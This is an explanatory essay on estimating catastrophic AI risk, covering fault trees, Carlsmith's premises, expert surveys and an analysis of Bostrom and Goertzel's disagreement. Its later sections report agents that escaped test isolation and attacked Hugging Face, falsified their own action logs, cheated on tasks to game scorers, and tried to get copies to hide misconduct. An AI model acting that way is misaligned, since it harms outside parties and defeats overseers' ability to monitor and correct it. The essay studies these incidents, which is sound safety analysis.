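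## From a list of risks to a probability

A taxonomy of AI risks leaves out how severe each risk is, how likely it is, how the risks depend on one another, and when they might happen. Similarly, a list of the ways a house can burn down is useful to the person who lives there, but an insurer could not set a premium from it. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), analyses of catastrophic AI risk such as those by Hendrycks and his co-authors are hard to use directly to decide which precautions should come first, how much risk to accept, or which of two policies is better.

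### Adding up the categories

Someone might try to get a total by estimating a probability for each category and adding the results. That works only if no event can fall into two categories. For any two risks, A and B, the correct formula is:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Categories of AI risk overlap a good deal. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed experts about the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository. The researchers point out that an AI helping someone make a biological weapon could belong under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". If an expert gives each of those subdomains a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does ranges from 10%, if every such catastrophe would involve both, to 20%, if none would.

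The experts judged each of the 24 risks more than 5% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years, even if people took reasonable precautions. Adding these probabilities together would be a mistake, because even at 5% each they total 120%. If the risks were independent and each had a 5% probability, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. If they were mostly different descriptions of the same few events, the chance might be little higher than that of the most likely risk. The taxonomy doesn't include the information needed to judge which case is closer to the truth.

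Because competition between developers makes other risks worse, a total that counts it alongside them also partly counts the same harm twice.

### Six conditions for a catastrophe

Engineers draw fault trees to show how events can combine to cause a failure, and have used them to study the safety of nuclear power stations. They put the failure at the top and work down through the events that could cause it. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. For example, a family might die at night if a fire starts, the alarm fails and nobody wakes up, so an AND gate joins these three events. An OR gate sits below the alarm's failure, because the alarm might fail if the battery is flat or if someone has disconnected it.

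Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a disaster that begins with a seed AI. Near the top are six conditions:

1. An AI can, in principle, improve itself until it is superintelligent.
2. People build a seed AI capable of doing so.
3. Containment fails, and the superintelligence gains enough of an advantage to take over the world.
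4. Human attempts to make its goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on its unsafe goals.

AND gates connect all six conditions, so preventing any one of them would prevent this kind of catastrophe. Sceptics who say that many things must all go wrong before AI destroys humanity are describing a tree of this shape. Drawing the tree lets both sides argue about particular conditions.

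Further down, Barrett and Baum use many OR gates. People might, for instance, build a seed AI with human-level general intelligence, or one that is worse than people at most things but very good at programming. They might also copy a whole human brain, which would require scanning it, turning the scan into a digital model and running the model. A ban on brain emulation would therefore leave several other routes open.

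Barrett and Baum did not know which gate to use for some parts of the tree. They list four kinds of safety measure for a seed AI: safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction while it improves itself, and anything else that might help. If any one of these is enough, the designers' efforts fail only when all four measures fail, but if all four are necessary, a single failure defeats them. If each measure failed half the time, independently of the others, the designers would fail about 6% of the time in the first case and 94% in the second. Barrett and Baum labelled the gate "AND/OR?" and named the choice of gate as a key uncertainty for future research.

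Their account of containment has a similar problem, apparently by accident. They write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail *or* if people cannot contain the resulting superintelligence. In the next sentence they require both, which makes more sense because a superintelligence that remains contained has not gained its decisive advantage. If each failure has a 50% probability and the two are independent, "or" gives a 75% chance that containment fails and "and" gives 25%, so anyone who wants to put numbers into the tree has to choose between them first.

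Barrett and Baum treated each condition as true or false instead of assigning it a probability, because many of the probabilities were highly uncertain. They hoped that others would estimate them later.

### Multiplying the steps

To get a probability from the six conditions, one multiplies:

P = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5)

The vertical bar means "given that". P(3 | 1, 2) is the probability that containment fails in a world where superintelligence is possible and someone has built a seed AI.

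If each of the six probabilities is 50%, the result is about 1.6%. At 80% it is 26%, and at 90% it is 53%. Two people could both call every step "likely", one meaning 80% and the other 90%, and their estimates of the probability of catastrophe would differ by a factor of two.

The words "given that" are easy to forget, and forgetting them can produce a large error. Suppose half of all developers are careless. A careless developer has a 90% chance of failing at containment and a 90% chance of failing to make the AI's goals safe, while a careful one has a 10% chance of each. Across all developers, each failure has a probability of 50%, so multiplying those two figures gives 25%. The right answer is higher:

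½ × 0.9² + ½ × 0.1² = 41%

When containment fails, the developer is probably one of the careless ones, so the chance that the AI's goals are also unsafe rises from 50% to 82%. Someone who estimates each step separately will miss this increase.

### What Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about

In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) used the tree to examine a dispute between Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, who both took the danger from superintelligence seriously. Baum and colleagues traced three of the men's disagreements to three of the six conditions.

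The disagreement about containment is about whether people would notice in time that an AI had bad values. Bostrom feared a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough to win. Goertzel thought a moderately intelligent AI would lie badly and reveal its bad values before it learned to deceive people. Baum and colleagues call this the "sordid stumble".

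Bostrom and Goertzel also disagreed about how hard it would be to give an AI good values. Bostrom argued that it would be easier to build a machine whose only goal is to count grains of sand than one with human values. Goertzel, drawing on Kaj Sotala, accepted that human values are harder to learn than most concepts, but noted that AI systems were becoming better at learning complicated things.

Finally, they differed on whether an AI that started with bad values would keep them. Bostrom expected it to protect those values, because a future version with different goals would not pursue its present ones. Goertzel suggested that nearly all superintelligent minds might arrive at the same values, though he conceded that these might be abstract enough to permit things people would find abhorrent.

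Baum and colleagues turned each position into a probability and then decided how much weight to give each man's view.

| Condition | Bostrom's view | Goertzel's view | Weight on Bostrom | Weight on Goertzel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Humans fail to make the goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
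| All three | 0.51 | 0.10 | | |

With these weights the combined probability is about 25%. Equal weights give 26%.

The table shows more clearly than a literature review could where the two men disagree. A reviewer would record that both worried about unsafe goals, and might count them as agreeing about the risk. Their estimates differ by a factor of five, mostly because of the two conditions about goals. The dispute over deception changes the estimate by only a fifth. On these figures, finding out how hard it is to teach an AI human values would do more to resolve the disagreement than finding out how well a young AI can lie.

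But the figures came from Baum and colleagues, not from Bostrom or Goertzel. They set the two men's probabilities of containment failure only 0.1 apart because containment also depends on other things, such as how fast the AI improves. A reader who thinks early detection matters more would get a different result. They sided with Goertzel on deception because, they argued, the AI systems of the time could recognise faces but were nowhere near able to outwit people with a web of lies. That argument depends on the technology of 2017, so anyone using the model now would have to look at newer systems.

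The method of averaging also affects the result. Baum and colleagues averaged the two views on each condition before multiplying, which suits someone who thinks Bostrom could be right about one condition and Goertzel about another. If one of them is probably right about all three, averaging their final probabilities makes more sense. With equal weights, this gives 31%, compared with 26% from averaging each condition first.

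They also assumed that the other three conditions were certain, so their estimate applies to a world where someone builds a seed AI and nothing deters it. They thought people might well never build one, which would make 25% too high, and warned that a single very low factor could reduce the estimate by several orders of magnitude. Taking other experts' positions into account could move the probability almost anywhere between 0 and 1. They recommended using the numbers mainly for illustration.

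The model is more useful for exposing conflicts between precautions. Keeping an AI isolated should make containment more likely to succeed, but it may also deprive the AI of human contact that could teach it good values. Goertzel's figures of 0.5 for containment failing and 0.4 for humans failing to make the goals safe multiply to 0.20. If strict isolation lowered the first to 0.3 and raised the second to 0.6, the product would be 0.18, hardly any improvement. If it raised the second to 0.7, the product would be 0.21, slightly worse than without isolation. These figures for isolation are invented, and Baum and colleagues did not estimate the real ones. Still, an official working from a list with "loss of control" in one row and "unsafe goals" in another could easily miss the trade-off.

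### Carlsmith's premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, also multiplies six probabilities, but he describes a different route to disaster and gives it a deadline. In a report for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, he considers whether the following will all happen by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from having power over people.
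2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but which still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
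6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith states that each premise is conditional on the ones before it. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

In Carlsmith's argument, many systems could each take a little power. The argument does not depend on a seed AI that improves itself explosively, or on one machine taking over the world. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is impossible could therefore dismiss Barrett and Baum's scenario but would still have to answer Carlsmith's argument.

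The two arguments also treat loss of control differently. Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that it is not in itself a catastrophe for people to lose control of their future. Carlsmith makes whether it would be a catastrophe the last question in his chain. A world in which machines rule and people live comfortably would therefore not count as a catastrophe in Barrett and Baum's model, but it might in Carlsmith's. Evidence about AI cannot settle which treatment is right, because that is a question about what is valuable.

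Carlsmith estimated the probability of all six at about 5%, and called the figure "highly-unstable". In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Small changes of opinion about each step could have doubled the estimate. If the six probabilities were equal, for example, raising each from about 61% to about 68% would raise their product from 5% to 10%.

Writing the premises down also lets other people look for evidence about each one. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) does this for some of them, using claims that are close but not identical to Carlsmith's premises. One of these claims, that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use, is not a separate premise in his list, so the number of steps in the argument depends on who sets it out.

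### Does counting steps make a disaster look unlikely?

One objection is that someone who wanted a reassuring answer could get it by splitting the argument into more steps. Few people like to write 99% beside a claim about the future, so each added step tends to get something like 80% or 90%, which lowers the overall probability. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, and 12 give 28%, even if the longer list describes the same event in more detail.

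Forgetting the words "given that" can also make an estimate too low. Suppose a person doubts Carlsmith's third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build. To estimate the fourth, he has to imagine a world in which the third is true and he was wrong about something important. If he instead imagines the world he expected, his estimate for the fourth will be too low.

A chain of premises can also omit routes to catastrophe that bypass one of them. If safe systems were only slightly harder to build than dangerous ones, Carlsmith's third premise would be false, but a careless company might still deploy a dangerous one. Multiplying the probabilities of his premises leaves out that possibility. A fault tree can include it with an OR gate, though this makes the tree larger. Carlsmith also says that there are many other ways to worry about AI, so his figure excludes other existential catastrophes,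 such as one caused by people deliberately misusing an obedient system.

One reply is that splitting a step does no harm if the new probabilities multiply to the original one. A step with a probability of 50% should become two steps of about 71% each. To check this, an estimator can estimate several steps as one and compare the result with the product of the separate estimates. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong, though it need not be the product. People also often make the opposite mistake and overestimate a probability, because a detailed story can seem more likely than it is. Multiplying the probabilities of its parts can help show how much has to happen for the story to come true.

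The estimate also depends on whether disaster or safety is split into steps. Someone could list six things that must all happen for AI to turn out well, such as developers learning to control it and every country enforcing the rules, and give each a probability of 80%. Multiplying them gives a 26% chance of safety and a 74% chance of disaster. If the six steps led to disaster instead, the same cautious 80% for each would put the risk at 26%.

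Carlsmith names the multi-step form of his argument as one of three reasons for caution, along with subjective probabilities and imprecise claims, and he added an appendix to deal with some of the difficulties. The objection to multi-step estimates is a good reason to check them against other estimates, but a weaker reason to prefer a single overall guess, since the person guessing may have the same biases and gives no steps for others to dispute.

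### An imagined combat aircraft

Both of these models concern a general-purpose AI, with little attention to the tasks it performs. McLean and colleagues had criticized the literature for this vagueness. In *When tomorrow comes*, Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to be more specific. They imagined an uncrewed combat aircraft controlled by AGI and used human factors methods to look for its hazards.

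Their methods start with a map of the system and work forward from possible failures, rather than backward from a disaster. In Work Domain Analysis, analysts map what a system is for, what values it should respect, what functions it performs and what equipment it uses. In the "Broken Nodes" version, they suppose that each item on the map fails in turn and ask what would follow. In Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork, analysts map the tasks, the people and machines that perform them, and the information that passes between them. In the "Broken Links" version, they cut the connections. They might ask, for example, what the aircraft would do if a cease-fire order never reached it.

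This attention to connections helps analysts find hazards they would miss by looking only for broken parts. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains that a hazard can arise from how components interact even when none has failed. For example, an aircraft could follow its orders perfectly while the officer giving them relied on a summary that left out nearby civilians.

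Salmon and colleagues sorted what they found into five categories:

- sub-optimal performance, where the system does its job badly;
- goal alignment, where it pursues its goals at the expense of other things that matter;
- superintelligence, where it becomes too intelligent for people to manage;
- over-control, which as its name suggests comes from too much control rather than too little;
- enfeeblement, a term that usually refers to people losing abilities because they rely on machines.

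The team judged that existing procedures for designing military equipment could handle most of the performance risks. The goal alignment and superintelligence risks were new to conventional safety management. The team wanted new controls on the developers, inside the AGI and in the wider organisation around it. In an earlier paper on the same kind of aircraft, *It’s risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (2022), they had used only the Broken Nodes method and concluded that the most critical risks did not come from poor performance.

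This is more useful to a commander than a general warning about AGI because it concerns a particular machine with a particular job. But the team had to imagine the aircraft, its crewless missions and the organisation that would operate it, and a different design might have different hazards. They also had to assume that AGI would exist and guess how it would behave. Analysts who cut links on a diagram will find the hazard of a machine becoming superintelligent only if they already think it possible, and several members of this team had spent years reading arguments that it is. Their agreement with that literature is therefore not much of an independent check on it. The five categories also don't provide a probability. To get one, someone would have to estimate how often each failure would happen in an aircraft that nobody has flown.

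### Asking 272 experts

In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts about the 24 kinds of risk, asking them directly for probabilities. They published the results in June 2026. The panel included AI safety specialists at the British and Korean safety institutes, academics, and risk managers from banks and other large companies, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

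The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds, three in this case. Between rounds, the experts see one another's ratings and reasons, without names, and can change their answers. This removes some disagreements that come only from misunderstanding a definition, and anonymity makes it easier to contradict someone famous. But because the experts read each other's arguments, the final answers are not 272 independent judgements.

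For each risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that might occur between late 2025 and late 2030. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no new precautions against AI risks, and for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they adopt measures that MIT Sloan describes as cost-effective and reasonable. The experts also rated who was most vulnerable to each risk and who was most responsible for dealing with it.

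Under business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The five they rated most severe on average were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. They put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition.

With mitigation, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. Competition fell below 10%. The competition estimate is rather hopeful, given how hard companies say it is to slow down alone, and the experts may have been imagining precautions that every company would adopt together. Each expert could picture different measures, so the difference between the two scenarios does not show how much any particular law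 would achieve.

The results confirm that counting entries in a database is a poor way to find the worst risks. Competition between developers made up 1% of the repository's entries, but it tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest average severity in the survey, at 3.49 out of 5. Some press coverage was less careful. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* presented the study as a correction to a debate preoccupied with science fiction, although the dangerous capabilities category, at the top of the experts' list, includes AI systems that deceive people and copy themselves.

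### What the experts meant by a catastrophe

The figures are less alarming, or at least alarming in a different way, given the definition of a catastrophe. It could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy. A very severe hurricane can cost more than $100 billion. In Carlsmith's argument, AI systems do ten times that much damage at the fourth step, before anyone knows whether humanity will lose control. Saeri and colleagues also cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of AI causing human extinction this century at roughly 3%. This does not contradict the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, which is an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, not of extinction.

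The experts may not all have had the same event in mind either. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some may have focused on money because it is easier to measure, and that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equally bad. A lasting authoritarian world government, for example, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Their summary of the scale also leaves a gap between "severe" financial harm, which runs up to $10 billion, and "catastrophic" financial harm, which starts at $100 billion. The scale had no column for one of the 24 risks, harm to AI systems themselves, and several experts said their ratings for it expressed confusion about the question.

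The study gives a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities. This interval reflects uncertainty about the experts' average opinion, not the true risk, so surveying thousands more experts could narrow it without anyone learning more about AI. Saeri and colleagues call the results a summary of "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and say that small changes to the definitions could move some risks above or below 10%.

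The panel also had ties to the literature it helped assess. Slattery, who led the work on the repository, helped design the survey. McLean and Salmon are among the survey's many co-authors, a good number of whom were also panellists. The systematic review, the aircraft study, the repository and the survey are therefore not four independent sources.

Even so, the survey provides estimates of likelihood, severity and timing, which the repository lacks, and anyone can compare its forecasts with events after 2030. It doesn't measure how the risks depend on one another, because the experts rated them one at a time. The experts also answered before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which might have changed some of their views.

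### Deciding without an exact figure

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) notes that there is little empirical evidence about AI catastrophes, which he considers fortunate. He accepts that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available, but reminds officials that they can ask experts for things other than probabilities.

They can ask, for instance, how large a risk would have to be to justify a precaution. Imagine a rule that costs $200 million over five years and would prevent one in ten of the catastrophes that would otherwise cause $100 billion in losses. It is worth having if the chance of such a catastrophe is above 2%:

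$200 million ÷ (0.1 × $100 billion) = 0.02

An expert who puts the risk at 5% and one who puts it at 20% can both support the rule without settling their disagreement, but they still have to judge whether it would prevent one catastrophe in ten. If it prevented only one in a hundred, the threshold would rise to 20%, and their disagreement about the risk would matter again.

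## Which predicted risks have been observed in AI systems

Nobody can check the experts' forecasts for 2030 yet, but much of the AGI risk literature is old enough to compare with events. This comparison is harder than checking the project surveys, which named and counted organisations, because writers on risk mostly described what an AI could do, and a claim that something is possible can be true even if it hasn't happened.

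A prediction deserves credit only if events could have proved it wrong. "People may lose control of AI" fails that test, because almost any accident involving software would fit it. More detailed warnings can also seem to fit events better than they do. For example, Everitt and colleagues warned about an AGI whose copies keep running after people switch off the original. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent sent its notes to a second agent with a larger computing budget, which took over its research. This resembles the warning, but the first agent did not copy itself, and OpenAI had started both agents in a test with tens of thousands of them.

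McLean and colleagues' six categories of risk concern machines at or above human level. People disagree about whether any existing system qualifies, so the events of 2025 and 2026 may fall outside the categories. Those events can still test steps in an argument about catastrophe, such as whether an AI will break rules to reach a goal, even where they can't test the argument's conclusion.

### Escaping from a test

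In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each ExploitGym task, an AI agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and relied on isolated environments to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had used an unauthorised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two of the investigators work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research,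 an AI safety organisation. They attribute about 95% of the activity to a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's working systems, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and linked it to the attack the next day.

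AI systems can therefore get past their developer's containment without being superintelligent. This counts against part of Turchin and Denkenberger's scheme, in which escape is a danger mainly from AI that is rapidly improving itself. Nobody had asked these agents to attack Hugging Face, and they were not redesigning themselves. However, the incident does not meet Barrett and Baum's condition for a containment failure, which also requires the AI to gain enough advantage to take over the world. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, after many others had stopped running.

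OpenAI also let the agents use a shared service to install the software they needed, so they were not in the sealed box described in some of the older literature. The agents found flaws in that service. An agent is of little use without tools and connections, and a developer has to secure every one it provides, so the incident may reflect more than poor security at OpenAI.

Human mistakes explain a good deal of what happened. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. According to OpenAI, agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and an internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an earlier ExploitGym run, but the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July the agents' activity knocked out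 the shared service, and investigators found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents were sending messages again the next day.

Rohin Shah expected smaller failures to come first, which looks right so far. He also hoped people would learn from them, but in June 2026 OpenAI let a test continue despite a clear warning. The company has since promised stronger isolation and monitoring, so it may learn more from a failure that became public than it did from the warning.

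### Pursuing the wrong goal

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 preprint by Dario Amodei and colleagues, contains one of the literature's better predictions, that reward hacking was "likely to become more common as agents and environments increase in complexity". Rose Hadshar quotes it in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*. The prediction could have turned out wrong if developers had fixed the problem with experience, or if more capable systems had followed people's intentions more closely.

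In an early example, OpenAI rewarded an agent in a boat-racing game for hitting targets along the course. The agent earned the most points by circling and crashing repeatedly, so it never finished the race.

Ten years after the prediction, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a fault in the test or used a strategy the task ruled out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

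The cheating made METR's main measurement, the model's 50% time horizon, unreliable. The 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
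| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these figures robust, and using one as the measure of the model's ability requires deciding whether cheating counts.

Observations so far fit the 2016 prediction well, but the comparison between models is not controlled. METR points out that the wording of prompts and tasks also affects how often a model cheats, and testers who look harder will find more cheating. A better test would give several generations of models the same tasks and use the same methods to detect cheating.

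OpenAI reviewed its training records and found some evidence of how the habit develops. Cheating had increased during the runs that contributed to the incident. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. Training strengthens behaviour that earns rewards, so success at cheating in one task can lead to cheating in others.

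In OpenAI's evaluation, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved.

METR (2025) monitored models' chains of thought, the text they generate while working through a problem, and concluded that the models cheated despite being aware that this went against users' intentions. METR therefore argued against the explanation that the models had misunderstood what people wanted.

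The ExploitGym agents' chains of thought suggest the same. Their instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw. Within hours they had found another way to produce the flags, but their reasoning text shows that they expected an automated scorer to check their method. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that scorer, while OpenAI's account puts more emphasis on a search for solutions. The attack was unnecessary, because the scorer did not check their method and they could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

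Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. The later investigation found that agents recognised in their reasoning text that the attack was out of scope and unethical, and then joined it, which contradicts the first claim. The second claim still looks broadly right. An agent can knowingly break a rule to complete a task without any wish to do harm. This is close to the risk described in the older literature, that a capable machine would give too little weight to everything except its goal.

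### Deceiving people and recognising tests

The Hugging Face incident looks more like Goertzel's "sordid stumble", in which an AI gives itself away by lying badly, than Bostrom's "treacherous turn". At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied expressed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained false entries. The false entries investigators found were small, obvious experiments. The agents also described their plans openly in their chains of thought, which OpenAI could read. Whenever they stated a purpose there for altering the records, it was to fool the automated scorer, not a person.

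The agents' actions sometimes affected people, as when one agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see, but the outside investigators found false entries in the transcripts they received. Both statements can be true only if the monitors rely on a different record from those transcripts.

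Goertzel's optimism also depended on people noticing bad behaviour in time. The agents gave themselves away repeatedly, but OpenAI did not connect them with the attack until a week after it ended.

Bostrom's prediction is much harder to test, because an AI that was waiting for its chance would look well behaved. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, which METR found reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. But if future models show far fewer faults, METR could become more concerned, because the models may have learned to evade detection. In some of the incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct.

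A fall in detected misbehaviour may mean that models misbehave less or that they hide it better. Suppose models misbehave 100 times in a month and monitors catch 90 cases. If the monitors catch only nine after the next round of training, the models may have misbehaved ten times, or they may have misbehaved 100 times and hidden 91. A sceptic could object, with some justification, that METR would worry whatever the monitors found. METR says that checking which explanation is right would require deep access to a developer's internal systems, which the usual tests before a model's release do not provide.

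A model can behave well in tests and badly elsewhere only if it can tell the two apart. In one experiment, models read transcripts of conversations and judged, better than chance, whether each came from an evaluation. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, object that this does not show that a model knows when it is itself being tested. An image classifier can tell indoor from outdoor scenes without knowing where its own computer is.

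Unlike that classifier, the ExploitGym agents applied what they had read about the benchmark to their own runs and changed their behaviour because of how they expected OpenAI to score them. METR also observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol. The main fear in the literature is of a system that behaves well because it recognises a test, whereas the ExploitGym agents misbehaved even though they treated their situation as a test.

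### AI that improves itself

Amodei claims that AI is speeding up work on its successors. This is a weaker claim than the older prediction that a seed AI would cause an intelligence explosion, because a single increase in speed does not produce one.

Suppose developers need 12 months to build each generation of AI. If AI assistance doubles their speed only once, each later generation takes six months. If every new generation doubles their speed again, the intervals are 12, six, three and one and a half months, and so on, so any number of generations would arrive within 24 months. Real development would run into limits long before that, but the example shows why the sign to look for is a speed-up that keeps growing.

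METR did not believe GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research, or that it had reached the critical level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR relied on OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend, because the cheating had made METR's own measurement unreliable. OpenAI had deactivated the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so outside investigators could not test it.

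The investigation of the attack is also an example of AI-assisted research. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises to study about 1,300 records, most of them extremely long. They delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages for them and used roughly $400,000 worth of access. They say they could not have done a similar investigation in that time without AI.

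The investigators also say that GPT-5.6 Sol had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. Its summary of the malicious change to Hugging Face's code did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. Because the model had also taken part in the attack, the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. Using it made the reading much faster, but they still had to decide how much of its output to trust, and they did not have time to check it all.

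None of this is evidence of an intelligence explosion. It is not strong evidence against one either, because the theory is about systems that can do all of this work well enough to build better successors.

### A less dramatic explanation

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticise research into "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend. They compare it to attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan, but researchers had not worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later documented every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. He found that the trainers had been unknowingly cueing the right signs, and funding for the field collapsed after he published.

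Summerfield and colleagues criticize the scheming research for relying on anecdotes, often lacking proper control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing its results in exaggerated terms. The widely told story that GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and lied to him about being an AI leaves out that a researcher suggested the website and used it on the model's behalf. In a well-known study of deliberate underperformance, the experimenters had told or trained the model to give wrong answers, so the result might show only that models follow instructions.

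A frightening story can also make an ordinary result seem alarming. Some experimenters tell a model both to finish its work and to shut down, then report that it sometimes resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest giving the model a similar conflict between two desserts. If it wavered between them, it would be behaving in much the same way, but the behavior wouldn't seem dangerous.

They say these faults do not show that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely, in future models. Some of the faults do not apply to the Hugging Face incident. Nobody had invented a story to tempt the agents into an attack, the victim was a real company, and the agents' instructions prohibited what they did. The investigators also had enough records to count how often some behaviours occurred, although they relied on AI for much of the counting.

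The warning about human motives still applies. Wijk and colleagues describe agents as altruistic, partly because some ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing but might give others useful information. OpenAI's simpler explanation is that it had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and this behaviour probably spread to unauthorised channels. That could explain the cooperation without loyalty, though the effect on Hugging Face would have been the same under either explanation.

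OpenAI also calls the incident an "outlier scenario", a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. After the attack, OpenAI ran ExploitGym again with the instructions and software it uses in its commercial products. In these preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell more than a hundredfold. The experiments are the closest thing to a control condition, and they suggest that the models' behavior depends heavily on the setting. The attack is therefore a poor guide to how often a commercial chatbot will misbehave.

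It is a better guide to what can happen inside a laboratory, where a developer may run its most capable models without those protections. The behaviour also occurred outside hacking tests. In May an agent tried to get around its network restrictions because a spreadsheet task referred to files that it could not open. The agent that entered the Medicare portal in June had been working on questions about health data. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents and have the most serious investigated in more depth, ideally by independent researchers.

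The Hugging Face investigation was only partly independent, because OpenAI chose the period it covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators did not examine whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Their findings can show that the behaviour occurred on a large scale, but not how common it is.

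### Power-seeking in 2023 and in 2026

Hadshar's review is a useful baseline because she graded the evidence in 2023, before any of these incidents. She used published work and interviews with six researchers, none of whom were sceptical of existential risk from AI. She found strong evidence of reward hacking, which she calls specification gaming, although most of the clear cases came from games and other toy settings. She found less evidence of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that works well in training but leads to unwanted behaviour in new conditions. She found no public example of a misaligned AI seeking power, and judged the overall evidence "concerning but inconclusive".

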